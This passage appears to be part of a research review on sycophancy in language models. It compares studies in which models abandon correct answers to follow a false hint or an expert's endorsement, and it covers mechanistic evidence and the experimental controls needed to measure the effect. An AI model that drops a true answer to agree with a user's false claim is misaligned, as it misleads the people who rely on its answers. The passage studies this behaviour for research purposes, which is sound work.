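A prompt can shift a model's answer toward an option even if it doesn't state that the option is correct. In *Locating Sycophancy*, the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor endorsing B. De Marez and colleagues' controls named no option, so their near-zero flip rates do not rule out this effect.

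Suppose a bare mention of Sydney has a push of 2, an unattributed claim a push of 3 and an expert's claim a push of 4. If the truth margin is 3.5, only the expert's claim flips the answer, although three quarters of its push would have occurred without the expert. If the margin is 2.5, the unattributed claim is enough to flip it. To measure social pressure, a researcher should therefore subtract the push of the unattributed claim from that of the expert's claim on the same items.

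The speaker makes some difference in De Marez and colleagues' experiment. An expert caused flips more than twice as often as a majority, and a very sure user caused them nearly three times as often as a very unsure one. Their flip rates can't show how much of each effect would remain if the claim had no source.

### Moving to the bait or losing the answer

With only two options, a model that stops choosing the true answer has to choose the bait. A prompt that only erased the model's preference would therefore still lead it to choose the bait about half the time. Only the expert's rate of 55% is higher than this, and only slightly. The size of S_t is more informative than the flip rate here, because S_t would be near zero if the preference were erased and strongly negative if the model had come to prefer the bait.

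With more options, the answers show whether a model that abandons the right answer moves to the wrong option suggested to it or to another one. In *PROOF*, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open-weight models on 16,637 factual questions with up to ten candidate answers, plus "I don't know" and "No correct option". Two versions of each question endorsed a wrong option, one as a hint and the other as an expert's view. The researchers counted how many right answers the models abandoned and, separately, how often they moved to the endorsed option.

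Under the more damaging of the two versions, each model lost between 9% and 79% of its right answers. Models switched to the endorsed option between 0.04% and 27.5% of the time. For example, Llama 3 8B lost 72% of its right answers when an expert endorsed a wrong option, but it switched to that option less than 1% of the time. Many of the lost answers changed to "I don't know", "No correct option" or a different wrong answer.

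Chetvergov and colleagues also reworded the instructions in six neutral ways. A more concise instruction caused both the largest fall in accuracy, 26.5 points, and the largest rise, 14.8 points. The fall occurred in Qwen2.5 14B, which had answered 36.9% of the questions correctly under the original wording. It therefore lost at least 72% of its right answers (26.5 out of 36.9) without anyone suggesting a wrong one, compared with 60% when given the false hint. For this model, ordinary sensitivity to wording could explain most of the apparent damage from the hint.

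These prompts made it unusually easy not to follow the hint, because they told the model to verify the claim, described the expert as "alleged" and let the model abstain. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) used prompts with none of these features. It gave 22 models 1,302 four-option questions, with and without a confident false claim from an expert in the field, and sorted each pair of answers into one of eight categories.

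| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Category | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Robust correct | 238 | 1,191 |
| Right | Bait | Sycophantic compliance | 698 | 7 |
| Right | Another wrong option | Eroded correctness | 3 | 3 |
| Bait | Bait | Reinforced error | 125 | 35 |
| Another wrong option | The same wrong option | Stubborn error | 15 | 45 |
| Another wrong option | Bait | Convergent error | 222 | 5 |
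| Wrong | A different wrong option, not the bait | Confused drift | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Self-correction | 1 | 14 |

GPT-4 switched away from 701 right answers, and in 698 of those cases it chose the bait, although two other wrong options were available. De Marez and colleagues' expert prompts are closer to the prompts used there than to the ones in *PROOF*, so most of the flips they found are probably also switches to the bait. Adding a third option would test this directly.

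The table also shows why the starting answer matters. *PARROT*'s main measure, the follow rate, counts every answer that matches the bait under pressure, even if the model gave the same answer to the neutral prompt. GPT-5's follow rate is 3.6%, or 47 questions, but it had answered only seven of those correctly on the neutral prompt. Those seven are 0.6% of all the questions it had answered correctly.

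Counting only the questions a model had answered correctly can change which model looks more robust. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a slightly lower follow rate than GPT-4o mini (17.2% compared with 18.4%), but it moved to the bait on 12.3% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 6.8% for GPT-4o mini. The last two figures rely on one neutral answer per question, so they include lucky guesses that De Marez and colleagues' two checks would be more likely to remove.

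### Is the knowledge overridden or damaged?

A flip doesn't change the model's parameters. While the false claim is in the prompt, it may disrupt the process that finds the right answer, or it may redirect that process to the bait.

Chen and colleagues traced this process in their three models. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer adds to a running set of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers ran each question with and without a user's wrong opinion, then copied activations from the neutral run into the run with the opinion, one layer or one head at a time. If copying an activation restores the right answer, the activation it replaced had helped produce the wrong one.

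In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the residual stream of the last token began to restore the right answer at around layer 12 of 32. When the prompts had two letters exchanged instead of an opinion added, copying had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model starts to settle on an answer. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model selects an answer.

A small number of attention heads in the earlier layers carry the user's opinion. A linear probe could decode the user's wrong answer from these heads but could not reliably decode the right answer, whether or not the prompt included the opinion. Disabling a few of these heads removed most sycophantic answers in Llama and barely reduced accuracy on neutral prompts. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the user's opinion was spread over more heads.

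The heads seem to respond to which answer the user prefers, not just to its letter or wording. In one test, the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it. Eight of the ten heads with the largest effects were the same as when the user gave a letter, and eight of ten also matched in a test without options.

These results favour redirection over disruption, because the model can still find the right answer in the same prompt once the signal from the opinion is gone. They do not show that the model selects the right answer and then hides it. The later heads, which select the answer, carried the right answer in the neutral run but the bait in the run with the opinion. The evidence therefore does not support saying that the model "knew the answer and chose to agree".

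Other kinds of pressure may work differently. When the user wrote "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, only four of the top ten heads were the same. Several of the others carried the original right answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. But the model had already written that answer earlier in the conversation, so the heads could have read it from the text instead of recalling the fact. Each explicit claim in the experiments was also attributed to the user, so they don't show whether the same heads would carry a claim without a speaker.

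Asking the question again is a simpler test of whether a fact remains accessible. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026), a model first had to answer two wordings of a question correctly. A user then argued for a false answer over up to four turns. As soon as the model adopted it, the researchers saved the conversation and continued it in several ways. For Llama 3.2 3B, they asked the same final question after four different histories in each of 46 such cases.

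| History before the final question | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, including the false claims | 16 of 46 (35%) |
| Only the original question and the model's right answer | 32 of 46 (70%) |
| Only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 of 46 (91%) |
| None | 41 of 46 (89%) |

The high rate without any history is not surprising, because conditions are much the same as when the model first passed the test. The top row is more informative because it shows that in about a third of the cases, the model could give the right answer while the false claims and its own agreement with them were still in the prompt. In the rest, something in the conversation prevented a right answer, but the model hadn't lost the ability to give one.

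A wrong result on this repeat test doesn't always mean the model still endorses the bait. In an earlier run with 126 cases from five models, the final question included an instruction to disregard previous claims. With the full conversation in the prompt, 68 answers were right. Of the other 58, 20 repeated the false answer, 36 abstained or hedged, and 2 gave something else.

Models that adopt false answers at similar rates can differ greatly in how often they answer correctly when asked again. In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer on 95.8% of the questions it had passed, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so on 92.5%. When asked again in the same conversation, Llama was right in 24 of 300 cases and the DeepSeek model in all 62. Each model had its own set of questions, so this is not a controlled comparison. In the controlled follow-up, the difference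 between the full and neutral histories was statistically significant only for Llama.

Dutta and colleagues make no claim about how models store facts. They show that removing the conversation can discard valid corrections. When a model changed its answer, they asked it again without any history and kept the new answer only if two wordings agreed. This eliminated the few false answers that had persisted, but on a separate set of questions where the user's correction was right, correct final answers fell from 163 of 200 to zero.

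### Which conclusions need another control

When an item has passed both checks, a flip supports the conclusion that the added statement changed the model's preference from the truth to the bait on a question the model can answer at least some of the time. Stronger conclusions require further tests.

| Conclusion | Further control |
|---|---|
| The model deferred to a person or an authority | The same claim without a speaker, and a bare mention of the bait |
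| The model adopted the bait and did not just lose its answer | Other wrong options, a way to abstain, and neutral rewordings |
| One model is less sensitive to pressure than another | Pushes on items with equal truth margins, adjusted for each model's logit scale |
| The model would give way in a conversation | The same claim after the model has answered |
| The fact remains accessible after the flip | The same question again, with the false claim still in the prompt and with it removed |
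| The claim redirected the search for an answer | Interventions on the model's activations |

Some of these controls would take little work. De Marez and colleagues could add "The answer is Sydney" and "One of the options is Sydney" to their 13 statements and measure how strongly each one pushes the model's answer on the items they have already filtered.
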